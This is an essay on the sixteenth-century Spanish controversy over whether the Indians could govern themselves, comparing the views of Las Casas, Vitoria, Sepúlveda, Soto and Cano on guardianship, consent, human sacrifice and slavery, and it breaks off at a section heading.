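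Aristotle said that a self-sufficient city needs farmers, craftsmen, warriors, men of wealth, priests and judges. Las Casas described how Indian societies provided each of these groups. If they did, they met Aristotle's own requirements for a complete political community, and it was hard to call their members natural slaves.

Las Casas also argued that mild weather, healthy land and a sober diet had given the Indians good minds. Mair had used the same sort of climate theory to conclude that they were natural slaves, so the theory could not settle whether they were inferior.

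Las Casas's best example was Peru. He described Inca kings who kept a census of births and deaths, taxed lightly, and filled storehouses to supply the army and feed the people in lean years. He said their soldiers would not touch fruit hanging over the road. He had seen parts of the Roman road from Spain to Italy, and he thought the two great Inca highways, one along the coast and one through the mountains, were far better built. He also wrote that the kings never dined without sharing their own plate with a few poor people.

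Las Casas had never reached Peru, and he clearly idealised it. The census, the storehouses and the roads were real, but the claim about light taxation is doubtful, and the story of the king's table sounds like a saint's life. He also claimed that the kingdoms of the Indies had lived at peace with one another, but the Incas and the Mexica of Tenochtitlan had both built their empires by conquest during the previous century or so.

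The idealisation is worse in his most famous book, the *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies*, written in 1542, which describes the Indians as free from malice, ambition and greed. Church Life Journal's *The New Black Legend of Bartolomé de Las Casas* concludes that the people he describes hardly seem real. Such praise also let opponents attack his case by pointing to any cruel or greedy Indian, although he only needed to show that the Indians could govern themselves.

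### Greeks, Romans and early Spaniards

Las Casas compared the Indians with the ancient peoples his readers admired most. He claimed that they equalled many famous nations in government and surpassed the Greeks and Romans in following natural reason. He also claimed that the Indians chose virtuous men as their gods, whereas the Greeks and Romans worshipped criminals. Since every nation thinks of God as the best thing imaginable, he argued, the Indians had the better idea of God. This argument works only if his account of Indian religion is right.

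Las Casas's comparison with Spain was more effective. He quoted the Roman historian Pompeius Trogus, who wrote that the Spaniards had been a barbarous people until Augustus conquered them and brought them under law. He asked Sepúlveda whether this war to civilise them had been just, and whether the Spaniards had been wrong to resist. Sepúlveda could have answered yes to the first question, since he held that the Romans had justly subdued other nations. But Las Casas also asked whether the Romans could have shared out Sepúlveda's own ancestors in Córdoba by the head and sent them to dig for gold and silver. The example also undermines the belief that a barbarous people must be naturally inferior, since a Spaniard would hardly admit that his own ancestors were naturally inferior.

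Las Casas then argued in the Eighth Reply that the Indians learned quickly and had made remarkable progress in reading, writing, singing, playing instruments, grammar and logic. Sepúlveda had dismissed their craftsmanship because birds and spiders also make things skilfully, but that objection does not apply to grammar and logic, which animals cannot learn. The Franciscan college at Tlatelolco, which opened in 1536, taught Latin and logic to the sons of Nahua nobles, which independently supports Las Casas's claim.

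He also explained why honest Spaniards might have misjudged the Indians. Most colonists arrived after war and forced labour had killed most of the people and destroyed their governments. They saw the resulting confusion and assumed the Indians had always lived like that. Vitoria had blamed the Indians' apparent dullness on a poor upbringing, but Las Casas often blamed the Spaniards for what other Spaniards took as signs of barbarism.

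### Oviedo as a witness

Sepúlveda relied on Oviedo's *History*, which the Council of the Indies had approved. According to Church Life Journal, Oviedo described the Indians as naturally lazy, vicious and cowardly. Las Casas replied that the Council could not know whether everything in the book was true, and that the book contained almost as many lies as pages. He also argued that Oviedo was unfit to testify against the Indians because he was their capital enemy and had enslaved them himself.

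The objection is fair, but Las Casas overstated his proof when he wrote that Oviedo had admitted in his own book to being a plunderer and exterminator. Glanville and colleagues looked up the two passages he cited. In one, Oviedo mentions his post as the crown's inspector of gold, and in the other, some large nuggets he had weighed. The passages show that Oviedo had an interest in the gold trade, but he doesn't confess to murder in them.

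Las Casas told Sepúlveda to his face that he should have asked the friars who had lived among the Indians for years. They were better placed to know, and many had learned the languages. But the friars also had a reason to rate the Indians highly, since their missions depended on the Indians' being able to learn the faith, and Schulz notes that Las Casas wrote everything to defend the Indians. Institutions that hostile witnesses also described, such as the cities, markets and courts of Mexico, are therefore stronger evidence than anyone's opinion of the Indians' character.

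### Duties that nobody may enforce

In the *Defense*, Las Casas argued that even if the Indians had no keenness of mind or artistic ability, they would not be obliged to submit to more intelligent people, and nobody could make war on them for refusing. He reasoned that natural law obliges people to do many things that nobody may force them to do. People ought to be virtuous and repay favours, for example, but nobody punishes them if they do not.

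Sepúlveda had moved directly from what the Indians ought to do to what the Spaniards could make them do. Las Casas required a separate reason for using force, such as rebellion or injury to others. He added that any nation, however barbarous, could lawfully defend its freedom against a more civilised invader. He later used the same distinction between duty and force to explain what Spain could claim under the papal grant.

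### Consent and the papal grant

Unlike Vitoria, Las Casas believed that the bull of Alexander VI had given the kings of Castile a valid title to supreme dominion over the Indies. Sepúlveda accused him of contradicting himself, arguing that if the title was valid, the Indians had to obey.

In the Twelfth Reply, Las Casas answered that the purpose of the grant was to convert the Indians. The pope had known that they lived peacefully, and he told the monarchs to send learned and God-fearing men to teach them. Ferdinand and Isabella had understood this, since in their first instructions after the discovery they ordered Columbus to treat the Indians lovingly and punish anyone who harmed them. In her will, Isabella asked her heirs to protect the Indians' persons and property. Las Casas concluded that the pope had made the king of Castile an overlord, rather like an emperor, above native rulers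 who kept their own authority. Their idolatry did not take away that authority, because the Bible calls pagans such as Nebuchadnezzar kings.

He also held that before a people was baptised, the Spaniards had only a right to preach to them. The Church had no jurisdiction over the unbaptised and could remove their rulers only in rare cases, for instance if one ruler alone was obstructing the preachers. Once a people had freely accepted the faith, the Church could give them a Catholic sovereign to protect the faith.

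Las Casas rewrote this passage before he printed it in 1552. Glanville and colleagues translate both versions. In the manuscripts he said only that the Church had a stronger claim over converts, and referred to a separate treatise on Castile's title. In the printed text he argued that converts who refused to accept the king of Castile sinned, but that nobody could make war on them for it as long as they kept the faith and observed justice, because the king's rule was for their benefit and a war would destroy them. If the king ruled for his own profit, his rule became tyrannical.

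The translators see in the new text a right to reject Spanish rule even after conversion. The right is limited, because Las Casas still thought the Indians ought to accept the king and objected only to forcing them. He hardly expected them to refuse, and predicted that if the Spaniards were kind, the Indians would come dancing to offer their submission. His evidence was Verapaz in Guatemala. Spanish attacks had put the region in turmoil, but he and other Dominicans had entered it without soldiers, helped by Indians whom the local people trusted. He did not say what the Church should do if a people heard the friars politely, accepted baptism and then kept refusing the king for generations.

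He went further in two late treatises, *De thesauris* (on the treasures of Peru, 1563) and *Doce dudas* ("Twelve Doubts", 1564). Both relied on the lawyers' distinction between a right to obtain a thing and a right in the thing itself. He argued that the pope's grant gave the kings of Castile only a right to obtain sovereignty, much as a man who has been promised a house does not yet own it. To acquire jurisdiction, they needed the free consent of both the native rulers and their peoples. Consent given from fear or ignorance did not count. He also held that a majority could not sign away the liberty of those who refused, because liberty belonged to each person.

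Since nobody had obtained such consent, Las Casas concluded that the Spanish kings did not yet lawfully govern Peru. He advised Philip II to restore the Inca ruler, who was still holding out in the mountains, and then to seek his agreement. For Las Casas, the papal grant kept other Christian princes out and made Castile responsible for the missions, but it gave Spain no power to command anyone in the Indies.

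This theory of consent is so demanding that other rulers besides the Spaniards would have failed to meet it. The Incas had conquered many of their subjects within living memory when the Spaniards arrived, and some of those subjects fought beside Pizarro. Las Casas mostly took obedience to native kings as proof that their people accepted them, but he would not take obedience to the Spaniards as proof that the Indians accepted Spanish rule.

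Modern readers also disagree about whether Las Casas was still serving the empire. Church Life Journal contrasts two Peruvian writers. Gustavo Gutiérrez, the founder of liberation theology, sees him as a defender of every person's freedom to choose a religion, while Daniel Castro, in *Another Face of Empire*, charges him with a kind of bad faith. Castro's charge has some force against the works of 1552, in which Las Casas was sure that the Indians would choose Spain, but less against the treatises of the 1560s, because a man who wanted above all to preserve the empire would not have told the king to give Peru back.

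### His record on African slavery

In 1516 Las Casas proposed that the crown relieve the Indians of Hispaniola and the other islands by allowing colonists to bring in black and other slaves. He repeated the idea in 1518. That year Charles V gave a courtier a licence to ship 4,000 Africans, which the courtier sold to Genoese merchants. In 1531 Las Casas again asked for several hundred slaves. He encouraged the trade but did not start it, since Spaniards had been taking enslaved Africans to the Caribbean from the first years of the century.

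Las Casas described his change of mind in his *History of the Indies*, writing in the third person. He had assumed that the Portuguese captured Africans in just wars. When he later learned how they actually obtained them, he concluded that enslaving black people was as unjust as enslaving Indians. He was not sure that his ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God, and under Vitoria's rule about acting in doubt they would not have. He also devoted several chapters to condemning the Portuguese raids on the African coast. But he asked that nobody publish the book for forty years, and it was not printed until 1875, so his repentance did nothing for the Africans whom his proposals had helped to enslave.

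Las Casas defended his early proposal by relying on the ordinary law about captives in a just war, not by calling Africans slaves by nature. But until Africans began dying in the sugar mills, he had also shared the colonists' belief that they were so hardy they hardly ever died of illness. Aristotle had treated a strong body as a sign of the natural slave.

In principle, Las Casas's defence of the Indians covered Africans too, and he said so once he knew the facts. But for some thirty years he believed what the Portuguese traders told him, although he rejected Oviedo's account of the Indians. Even after he repented, he objected to unjust capture but not to legal slavery itself, so anyone who believed a trader's claim that a slave had been justly captured could still buy that slave with a clear conscience.

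### Las Casas and Vitoria

Vitoria and Las Casas used much of the same evidence, and both argued from providence. But Las Casas praised the Indians far more than Vitoria did, and he was more interested in their right to govern themselves than in what makes someone an owner. He accepted the papal grant that Vitoria rejected, yet he left Spain with fewer grounds for ruling. Vitoria counted the Indians' free choice as one of several possible grounds for Spanish rule, and thought a majority could make that choice for everyone. In his late works, Las Casas made consent a condition of any lawful Spanish rule. Gomes reports that Thomas Varacalli similarly argues in a dissertation that Vitoria defended parts of the conquest through the law of nations, while Las Casas condemned it more broadly. But Las Casas allowed kings to govern lawless barbarians without first asking their consent, and Vitoria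 thought a similar incapacity might justify Spanish rule over the Indians.

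## If a people really were deficient, could others govern them?

The defenders of the Indians answered that the charge of inferiority was false, and that it would give Spain no rights even if it were true. The first answer depends on the accuracy of reports about the Indians, and it does little for a people without towns or magistrates. The second protects such a people too, but anyone who gives it must explain why nobody objects when a guardian governs an orphan. Vitoria came to this difficulty at the very end of his 1539 lecture. Melchor Cano, who took over his chair in 1546, argued that year that guardianship could not justify a conquest.

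### Vitoria's eighth title

In the third part of the lecture Vitoria listed the titles by which the Indians might lawfully have come under Spanish rule. Most depend on what somebody does, such as the Indians attacking peaceful traders or choosing the king of Spain as their lord, but the eighth depends on what the Indians are like. Vitoria seems to have been unsure whether to count it, since he had announced "seven or eight" lawful titles and called the seventh the last, then added an eighth. "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it," he said.

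The argument has five steps:

1. The Indians are not wholly without intelligence, but they are not far from it.
2. They are therefore unfit to set up or run a lawful state by ordinary human and civil standards.
3. If they had no intelligence at all, the Spanish sovereigns could govern them, and would even have a duty to, as if they were infants.
4. People close to that condition are hardly better at governing themselves, so the same principle applies to them.
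5. The Spanish sovereigns may therefore administer their country, appoint governors for their towns and even give them new lords, so long as this is clearly for their benefit.

Vitoria supported the opening steps of the eighth title by claiming that the Indians had no proper laws or magistrates and could not even manage their families. He said they had no literature, arts, careful farming or craftsmen, and that their food was hardly better than that of animals. This contradicts the first part of the same lecture, where he cited their laws, magistrates, marriages and workshops as proof that they could reason. The eighth title also conflicts with the two before it, where he assumed that Indian states could elect a foreign king by majority vote, fight lawful wars and make alliances. He mentioned a report that the Tlaxcalans had bargained with the Spaniards for help against Mexico, which a people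 close to infancy could not have done.

Vitoria was probably repeating other people's opinions in the eighth title. He said that some thought the title lawful, and he attributed the reports of the Indians' dullness to those who had been among them. He had already conceded a little to these reports in the first part, where he granted that the Indians had lacked the reasoning they needed to seek out what salvation requires. He might instead have had different peoples in mind in the two passages, since the Indies contained both the cities of Mexico and small bands in the forests, but he wrote of the barbarians as a single class in both.

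### What Vitoria was sure of

Vitoria's hesitation was mostly about whether the Indians were as dull as people claimed. He said there was no doubt that the Spanish sovereigns could and should govern a people with no intelligence at all. He also said it seemed undeniable that they could govern the Indian adults if the claims about them were true.

He had more reason to doubt the fourth step. The law of guardianship sets a threshold of competence, and someone who barely meets it is as free as someone far above it. A people barely able to govern itself also meets the threshold.

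In the eighth title, Vitoria asked only whether the Indians could run a lawful state. If they could, it made no difference how much wiser the Spaniards were. Sepúlveda instead compared peoples with one another, so a people could improve a great deal and still owe obedience as long as the Spaniards stayed well ahead.

Vitoria held that nobody could disturb the Indians' peaceful possession without showing a cause, and a title he did not dare to affirm hardly meets that requirement. He did not say so, but it follows that the eighth title could not have justified the conquest of Mexico or Peru on the evidence he had.

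Vitoria treated the Indians' supposed dullness as grounds for Spanish power over them only in the eighth title. Elsewhere in the lecture he treated it as a reason for the Spaniards to hold back. He thought the Indians' acceptance of the king of Spain as their lord was invalid because they acted from fear and ignorance and perhaps did not understand what the Spaniards wanted. He also excused timid and slow-witted people who attacked armed strangers out of fear.

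Vitoria attached one condition to the argument, that Spanish rule serve the welfare of the Indians and not merely the profit of the Spaniards. He warned that all the danger to the soul lay here. The word "merely" allows the Spaniards some profit, whereas Soto held that a natural master may not use natural slaves for his own benefit at all. Even so, Pagden remarks in *Defending Empire* that the condition seems to forbid Spain to ship home gold and silver from Mexico and Peru to pay for wars against other Christian princes.

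Vitoria then added that the doctrine of natural slavery might give the argument some support. He said that all these barbarians were natural slaves, so the Spaniards might "in part" govern them as slaves. He had already denied that anyone is by nature a slave whom others may own or sell, so he presumably meant that the Spaniards could direct their lives and work. *Francisco de Vitoria* (1988), an article by a Spanish legal historian, takes natural slaves here to mean people who cannot govern themselves. Brian Tierney, a historian of natural rights, has argued more generally that the Salamanca theologians redefined natural slavery rather than rejecting it. But a colonist with an encomienda could have accepted the new definition and gone on directing Indian labour as before, restrained only by the condition about the Indians' welfare.

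### Why Vitoria left the question open

How one explains Vitoria's hesitation depends partly on how one sees his relations with the crown. Allemann, in *Empire and the Right to Preach the Gospel*, describes a split among modern readers of the Salamanca theologians. Intellectual historians tend to think the theologians showed that the conquest had no just basis, while post-colonial scholars think they gave Charles V's empire a sophisticated defence. If the post-colonial scholars are right, the eighth title looks like a concession to the crown.

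The end of the lecture gives this some support. Right after the eighth title, Vitoria considered what would happen if none of the titles held. He reassured listeners that trade could go on and that the king could tax the gold and silver from it, perhaps at a fifth or more. He added that because so many Indians had become Christians, the king could no longer lawfully give up governing them altogether. Vitoria also had reason to be careful. In November 1539 Charles V ordered the prior of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars from lecturing, preaching or publishing on the subject without royal permission.

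But the emperor's letter came ten months after the lecture, so at most Vitoria could have foreseen it. Charles was not simply hostile to him, either. The 1988 article records that he sent Vitoria questions about the conversion of the Mexicans in 1537 and consulted him about the baptism of adults in 1541. Allemann adds that the emperor once visited one of his classes. Vitoria had also argued in the lecture that the emperor was not lord of the world and that the pope could not give him the Indies. Someone who wanted to please the crown would hardly have rejected its main title to the Indies and offered instead a doubtful one that required it to govern for the Indians' benefit.

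Other scholars treat the eighth title as an academic exercise. Pagden says that Vitoria introduced it only for the sake of argument. According to the 1988 article, academic custom required such lectures to proceed dialectically, and Vitoria worked from general principles and hypothetical cases, so that only an inquiry into the facts could decide whether a particular conquest was lawful. In his essay on dominium, Pagden also argues that Vitoria and his successors cared less about the details of America than about refuting Luther's and Calvin's theories of sovereignty. All this would help to explain why Vitoria used premises that he had contradicted earlier in the lecture, but not why he put forward the other seven titles as lawful and refused to do the same for this one.

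The simplest explanation is that Vitoria did not know what the Indians were like. At the end of the second part he admitted that he had seen nothing written on Spain's titles and had never attended a discussion or council about them. What he knew of the Indians' abilities came from other people, so he could well have been sure of the principle while refusing to vouch for the facts. Caution towards the crown may also have played a part. His exact wording is uncertain, because he published none of his lectures and his students' notes preserve them in different versions.

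### The land where only children survive

Vitoria's best argument for guardianship was an imaginary case in which some accident killed all the Indian adults and left only boys and youths, who had some use of reason but had not reached puberty. He thought the Spanish sovereigns would certainly be justified in taking charge of and governing them for as long as they stayed in that condition. If so, he argued, the sovereigns could do the same for the parents, supposing the parents were as dull as people said.

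The fields in this case would belong to the orphaned children under Vitoria's rules on heirs and wards. Land that no family had claimed would belong to the children's town, if Veracruz was right that dominium over a territory rests first with the community. All the land would therefore have an owner, and a Spaniard who fenced off a field would be stealing it.

Vitoria's reason for letting the Spaniards govern was the commandment to care for one's neighbour, but that commandment applies to everyone. If a people's adults had all died and left only children, a neighbouring Indian people would have had at least as good a claim to govern them as Spain, and might have known their language. Elsewhere in the lecture Vitoria held that the pope could reserve preaching to the Spaniards, partly because they had paid for the voyages and partly because rival missions would quarrel. Those reasons favour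 Spain over France, but not over a neighbouring Indian people.

The dead king's son raises a further difficulty, because in Europe a child could inherit a throne while a regent governed in his name until he grew up. Vitoria allowed the guardians to give their wards new lords, which a regent may not do. If a boy can inherit rule as he inherits land, the Spaniards could govern for him but not replace him.

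Rulers who governed a people as guardians govern children would have to do so for the people's good. Roman law enforced this duty on ordinary guardians by letting the ward sue for a proper account when the guardianship ended. No court could have demanded such an account from the king of Spain, and the only sanction Vitoria mentioned was the danger to the ruler's soul.

Spanish rule would end when the children grew up. In Roman law a boy left guardianship at fourteen, so every boy who survived would be of age within fourteen years. After that, the Spaniards could go on governing only with the people's consent or under some other title.

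The step from governing the children to governing their parents is much weaker. Dull adults do not grow up, so their guardianship has no set end. Even if better schooling could cure them in a generation, the guardians would decide when they were cured, and would profit from never saying so. The adults also have their own rulers. In the imaginary case an accident removes everyone with authority over the children, but in Mexico the Spaniards removed the rulers. Adults can also organise resistance to a guardian they do not want.

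### Cano's objection from charity

Cano rejected the argument from guardianship because it required force. He was no enemy of Vitoria. He wrote that he and his colleagues were learned only so far as they followed him. Pagden summarises Cano's reasoning of 1546 in *Defending Empire*, and it comes to this:

1. Anyone who acts to secure another person's good is acting from charity.
2. No act of charity can involve coercion.
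3. The Spaniards would have to conquer the Indians before they could take them into their care.
4. So even if the Indians were like children who needed a civic education, the Spaniards could not take them into their care.

Cano compared the crown to a beggar, although the Spaniards claimed to be the ones giving help. A rich man may owe a beggar alms, but the beggar cannot take them by force. Cano seems to have meant that even if the Indians ought to accept good teachers, this gives the teachers no power to make them. Las Casas later argued similarly that natural law imposes many duties that nobody may enforce.

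The second step is too strong if it means that charity never permits force. Parents force medicine on a sick child out of love, and a passer-by may drag a stranger out of a burning house. Vitoria himself thought that the commandment to love one's neighbour allowed Christians to rescue innocent people by war, and a ban on all charitable force would also undermine that argument.

Cano has a better case if he means that charity gives people a reason to help but no authority to govern. Someone who pulls a stranger from a fire does not gain the right to run his household. A mother may force medicine on her child because she is its mother, and a guardian may overrule his ward because a will or a court has appointed him. Love guides how they use a power that they have from another source.

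Other passages in Vitoria support this reading. When he denied that the emperor was lord of the world, he argued that by natural law people are free from everyone except fathers and husbands, and that civil power rests on law. The king of Spain was not the Indians' father, so he needed a law that made him their guardian, but no human law covered both peoples. Pagden makes the related point that only positive law, the law a particular community makes for itself, can settle the rights of the insane, and before 1492 the Indians lived under their own laws.

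Cano's objection does not apply to the land of children, because the Spaniards could feed and teach the orphans without conquering anyone. But if a frightened eight-year-old threw stones at them, they would surely take the stones away and continue. If an adult's refusal counts and a child's does not, somebody has to decide who is capable of refusing, and the Indians' capacity matters again. Cano can avoid this only by basing his objection on the Spaniards' lack of authority rather than on the Indians' refusal. The Spaniards would then have no right to rule the adults, however little the adults understood, and they would also need a basis other than charity for ruling the children.

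Still, Cano's argument protects the Indians in a way that Vitoria's evidence of laws and cities cannot, because Cano found the conquest unlawful even after granting for the sake of argument that they were like children.

### Soto on rule without consent

Soto reached a similar conclusion from the example of Rome. Some Christian writers held that God had given the Romans the world because of their virtues, which would have made their empire a model for any people that thought itself better than its neighbours. Soto replied in his relectio of 1535 that, according to Rome's own historians, its right lay in its weapons. It had subdued many unwilling nations only because it was stronger. Pagden explains that although the Romans might have been able to teach less capable peoples the secular virtues, this did not give their empire God's approval.

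Soto held that a ruler receives political power only from the community acting as a whole. An emperor of the world would have needed at least a majority vote in a general assembly, and nobody could imagine such a meeting. He concluded, as Allemann quotes him, that the emperor had no right or dominium over the lands of unbelievers. In the damaged manuscript that Meirinhos studied, Soto also treated unbelievers as not subject to Christian norms before they converted.

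The same reasoning applies to a single people. The Spaniards' wisdom, however great, did not entitle them to rule the Indians without the Indians' consent. Soto therefore held that wiser people could teach others but not rule them.

Soto's principle gives less guidance about people who cannot consent. A community of infants cannot hold an assembly, so it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully become its ruler under his theory. Someone would still have to feed the children and settle their quarrels. Vitoria's answer, that the nearest capable adults should take charge temporarily, is more sensible than leaving the children alone, even if he chose the wrong adults.

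### The four positions compared

Las Casas accepted that some people could not govern themselves, but he gave property a very broad basis. His first principle in *Principios para defender la justicia de los indios*, which does not mention intelligence, is that dominium over things lower than man belongs to every human being, believer or unbeliever. He held that God's justice gives this dominium to mankind in common, and that natural law and the law of nations give it to particular owners.

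In the table, "partial deficiency" means a people has some reason but much less prudence than its neighbours, including the people of the eighth title, whom Vitoria described as close to incapable. "Total deficiency" means a people cannot govern itself at all, like infants, the insane or those Las Casas classed as lawless barbarians. "Open" marks a case that the writer's arguments do not settle.

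| Writer | What is at stake | No deficiency | Partial deficiency | Total deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepúlveda | Private property | Survives | Survives, unless they resist and lose it in war | Open |
| Sepúlveda | Political authority | Survives | Lost to a better people | Lost |
| Sepúlveda | Freedom from guardianship | Survives | Lost, by force if necessary | Lost |
| Vitoria | Private property | Survives | Survives | Survives in children and seems to in the insane; civil ownership of the insane open |
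| Vitoria | Political authority | Survives | Open | Guardians govern; whether native rulers keep their title is open |
| Vitoria | Freedom from guardianship | Survives | Open | Lost while the condition lasts |
| Soto and Cano | Private property | Survives | Survives (Soto) | Survives in children (Soto); open for the insane |
| Soto and Cano | Political authority | Survives | Survives unless the people consent to another ruler (Soto) | Open |
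| Soto and Cano | Freedom from guardianship | Survives | Survives; nobody may impose care by conquest (Cano) | Open where care needs no conquest |
| Las Casas | Private property | Survives | Survives | Open, though his first principle covers all human beings |
| Las Casas | Political authority | Survives | Survives | Lost; a king may govern them |
| Las Casas | Freedom from guardianship | Survives | Survives | Lost, but the king must use gentle means |

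Even Sepúlveda accepted that inferiority alone did not cancel ownership, and his opponents could defend the Indians' private property on principle, without proving that the Indians were intelligent.

Some of these writers defended self-rule on principle, and others relied on facts. Covarrubias relied heavily on facts about Indian towns and kings. Vitoria needed facts too, because he had no firm reply to the eighth title if the worst reports were true. Soto, Cano and Las Casas all denied that greater wisdom entitles one people to subdue another. This was enough to answer Sepúlveda, because he did not claim that the Indians lacked reason entirely.

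Vitoria and Las Casas both accepted that others could govern a people wholly unable to govern itself. This gave colonists a reason to describe the Indians as animals, so Las Casas still needed the evidence in his *Apologetic History* to answer them.

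## Do human sacrifice and cannibalism forfeit self-rule?

The argument from guardianship failed if the Indians could run their own affairs. But priests in the cities of Mexico cut out human hearts as offerings to the gods, and some Indian peoples ate human flesh. Defenders of the conquest said that people who did such things had lost the right to govern themselves through their own fault, however intelligent they were. The charge also threatened their personal liberty. Schulz (2024), in *El aristotelismo de Bartolomé de Las Casas*, points out that a theologian could reject natural slavery and still let Spaniards enslave Indians if he thought that sacrifice or cannibalism made war on them just.

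Sepúlveda treated cannibalism both as a ground for war, alongside the rescue of sacrificial victims, and as evidence of the Indians' inferiority. In the extracts from his dialogue translated as *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, Democrates says that the Indians thought a victory worthless unless they could eat their enemies, and so had never lived in the peaceful golden age of the poets.

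Las Casas denied that human sacrifice and cannibalism proved anything about the Indians' nature. Schulz argues that Las Casas took from Aristotle the idea that an old custom can be so persistent that it is mistaken for nature. Las Casas disapproved of these customs, blamed them on the devil and human weakness, and expected "grace or teaching" to overcome them gradually. Even if a custom is no sign of a defective mind, outsiders might still have a right to punish it or to protect its victims.

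### Punishing sins against nature

Innocent IV had argued from God's punishment of Sodom that the pope could punish pagans for breaking the law of nature. Later papal writers distinguished such sins from unbelief. They thought that nobody could prove to an Indian that he was breaking a law known only from revelation, but that anyone could show him by reason that eating people is wrong. They concluded that he had no excuse, and that a prince could make him keep a law he himself professed.

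Vitoria listed this among the false titles in the second part of his lecture. He concluded that Christian princes may not restrain the Indians from sins against the law of nature or punish them for such sins, even with the pope's authority. He gave several reasons:

- The pope cannot authorise the punishment, because he has no jurisdiction over unbelievers. St Paul had asked what business he had to judge people outside the Church.
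- If "sins against nature" means only certain sexual acts, the phrase leaves out murder, which is at least as grave. If it means every breach of natural law, then theft and fornication also justify war.
- Every kingdom has many sinners, so kingdoms would change hands daily. Christians who commit these sins are also guiltier than the Indians, because they know that they are sins.
- The other side admitted that the Indians may refuse to recognise the pope as their lord. But anyone who must accept the pope's sentence must also accept his authority to pass it.
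- There are clearer proofs that Christ's law comes from God than that fornication is wrong. If proof were enough to justify force, Christians could force the Indians to obey the Gospel.

Unlike the argument about kingdoms changing hands, the last argument relies on Vitoria's high opinion of the proofs of Christianity, which an Indian had no reason to share. Sepúlveda's rule that one must judge a nation by its public customs would protect Spain from the argument about kingdoms, but it does not establish that Spain had the authority to judge Mexico.

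Las Casas first denied, citing St Paul, that any human court could justly punish the Indians for their sacrifices. Sepúlveda had appealed to the Old Testament, where God ordered the Israelites to destroy the idolatrous peoples of Canaan. In the First Reply, translated by Glanville and colleagues, Las Casas answered that this order concerned those peoples alone and that the general law still applied elsewhere. He pointed out that God told the Israelites not to abhor an Egyptian, even though Egypt was the source of all idolatry. Vitoria had argued that Israel never took the land of unbelievers for sins against nature, although some of them sacrificed their own sons and daughters. In his reading, Israel fought because God had given it the land or because its enemies had attacked it or blocked its way.

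### Rescuing the victims

Vitoria nevertheless allowed a war to save people from sacrifice. His fifth lawful title covers tyranny by native rulers and laws that harm the innocent, such as laws permitting human sacrifice or the killing of uncondemned people for food. He said anyone may defend the victims without the pope's permission, because God has made everyone responsible for his neighbour, and that princes have this duty above all. The rescuers need not wait until a priest is leading someone to the altar. They may demand that the people give up the rite, and may make war if the people refuse. If nothing else will end it, they may change the people's rulers and set up a new government.

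Only someone with authority over an offender may punish him, but anyone may rescue a person in danger, as a traveller may stop a murder on the road. Vitoria had made this distinction a year or so earlier in a lecture on temperance, where he said that princes may fight peoples who practise human sacrifice and cannibalism because these practices wrong other human beings, not because they break natural law. The test that had shown the Indians to be owners, whether they could suffer a wrong (*iniuria*), also limited their self-rule, because their rulers' subjects could be wronged too.

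Vitoria added that it makes no difference if all the Indians accept the sacrifices and do not want the Spaniards to defend them, because nobody has the legal power to hand over himself or his children to death. On this view, a man cannot give away his life as he can a field. The argument is very strong for children. It is harder to apply to an adult who goes to the altar willingly, since the rescuers would be killing other people to prevent a death he accepts as part of his religion.

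A careful confessor would have had several doubts about this title. As with guardianship, neighbouring peoples had at least as good a claim as Spain to act on it, above all the Tlaxcalans, whose captured warriors the Mexica sacrificed. The word "uncondemned" also excludes people executed after a trial, so the title could not be used against the burning of heretics in Europe. Vitoria then blurred his own distinction by saying that Innocent was right on this point and that sins against nature can be punished. He presumably meant only sins that kill innocent people, but a reader looking for a justification could have quoted the sentence alone.

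Vitoria also did not say in that paragraph of his lecture how much killing a rescue may involve. Elsewhere in the lecture he told the Spaniards to go no further than necessity demands, and warned that wars and massacres might hinder the conversion of the Indians. Las Casas based the second step of his argument on the harm a rescue does, which Vitoria had not emphasized.

### Weighing the deaths

Las Casas accepted in his Latin *Apologia* that the Church had a duty to protect innocent people even among unbelievers. But he told the judges at Valladolid that a war to free the victims would kill more innocents than it saved, and that one must choose the lesser of two evils. Sepúlveda replied that Las Casas had miscounted. He said the Indians of New Spain had sacrificed more than 20,000 people every year, and he calculated that the Spaniards had therefore already saved 600,000 lives in the thirty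 years since the conquest.

In the Eleventh Reply, Las Casas said that the number sacrificed was not 20,000 a year, "nor one hundred, nor even fifty", because otherwise the Spaniards would not have found the country so full of people. He called the larger figure an invention of tyrants who wanted to excuse themselves. He wrote that the Spaniards had sacrificed more people to their beloved goddess Greed in any one year than all the Indians had sacrificed to their gods in a hundred. He asked why Sepúlveda, who wept for victims who died unbaptised, did not weep for the twenty million who had died unbaptised since the Spaniards came. In the *Short Account* he had put the dead at more than twelve million and probably more than fifteen.

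Neither man's figures for human sacrifice are reliable. Las Casas's argument from population fails, because a country of five million, a low modern estimate for central Mexico, could easily replace 20,000 people a year. His own figure is surely far too small. Glen Carman, who reviews the evidence in his study of Las Casas's arguments on sacrifice, notes that scholars avoid even rough estimates, though they tend to agree that the peoples of Mexico and Central America practised it on a large scale. Las Casas was much nearer the truth about the collapse of the population, though he counted all the dead as victims of the Spaniards, and epidemics killed a large part of them.

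Even so, Las Casas wins the comparison on Sepúlveda's own number, since at 20,000 a year the Indians would have needed a thousand years to kill twenty million people. Sepúlveda could object that the twenty million came from the whole of the Indies and the 600,000 only from New Spain, and that most of the dead perished from disease and forced labour, neither of which a rescue required. He could add that his total grew every year, while the war was over. Both sums leave out how many people would have died if someone had tried to end the sacrifices in another way, which should have decided the matter.

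Las Casas argued that there was another way, and this matters more to his case than the arithmetic. Sepúlveda had said that when innocent people die in a just war, their deaths are accidental, and the prince does not sin if his intention is good. Las Casas accepted this only where the war could not be won otherwise. If soldiers must storm a fortress to win, the deaths of children inside it are accidental. But if they could have won without storming it and had good reason to think children were inside, he held that they were as guilty as if they had meant to kill them, and that everyone responsible sinned mortally and owed reparation.

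He then applied the rule to the war as a whole. War consists of acts such as killing and robbing, which only necessity can excuse. Since preaching alone could end the sacrifices, war was unnecessary and therefore unjust from the start. It would kill children, women and labourers who had no part in the rite, and others who took part only because their princes and priests had ordered it.

The principle is sound, and it applies to Vitoria's title as well, since Vitoria allowed war and a change of rulers only if nothing else worked. But Las Casas had little evidence that preaching would work by itself. The friars began their main work in central Mexico after Cortés had conquered it, and they relied on Spanish power when they pulled down the temples. Las Casas also said nothing about the people the priests would sacrifice while the preachers were still trying to persuade them.

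Las Casas makes a stricter argument in the *Apologia*, that killing an innocent person is forbidden in every case. Theologians commonly held that a prohibition always binds, while a duty to help binds only when circumstances allow. By that rule, the Spaniards could not have killed one Mexican child to save a hundred. But without exceptions, the rule would also forbid storming the fortress, which Las Casas allowed where victory required it.

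### Sacrifice as a probable error

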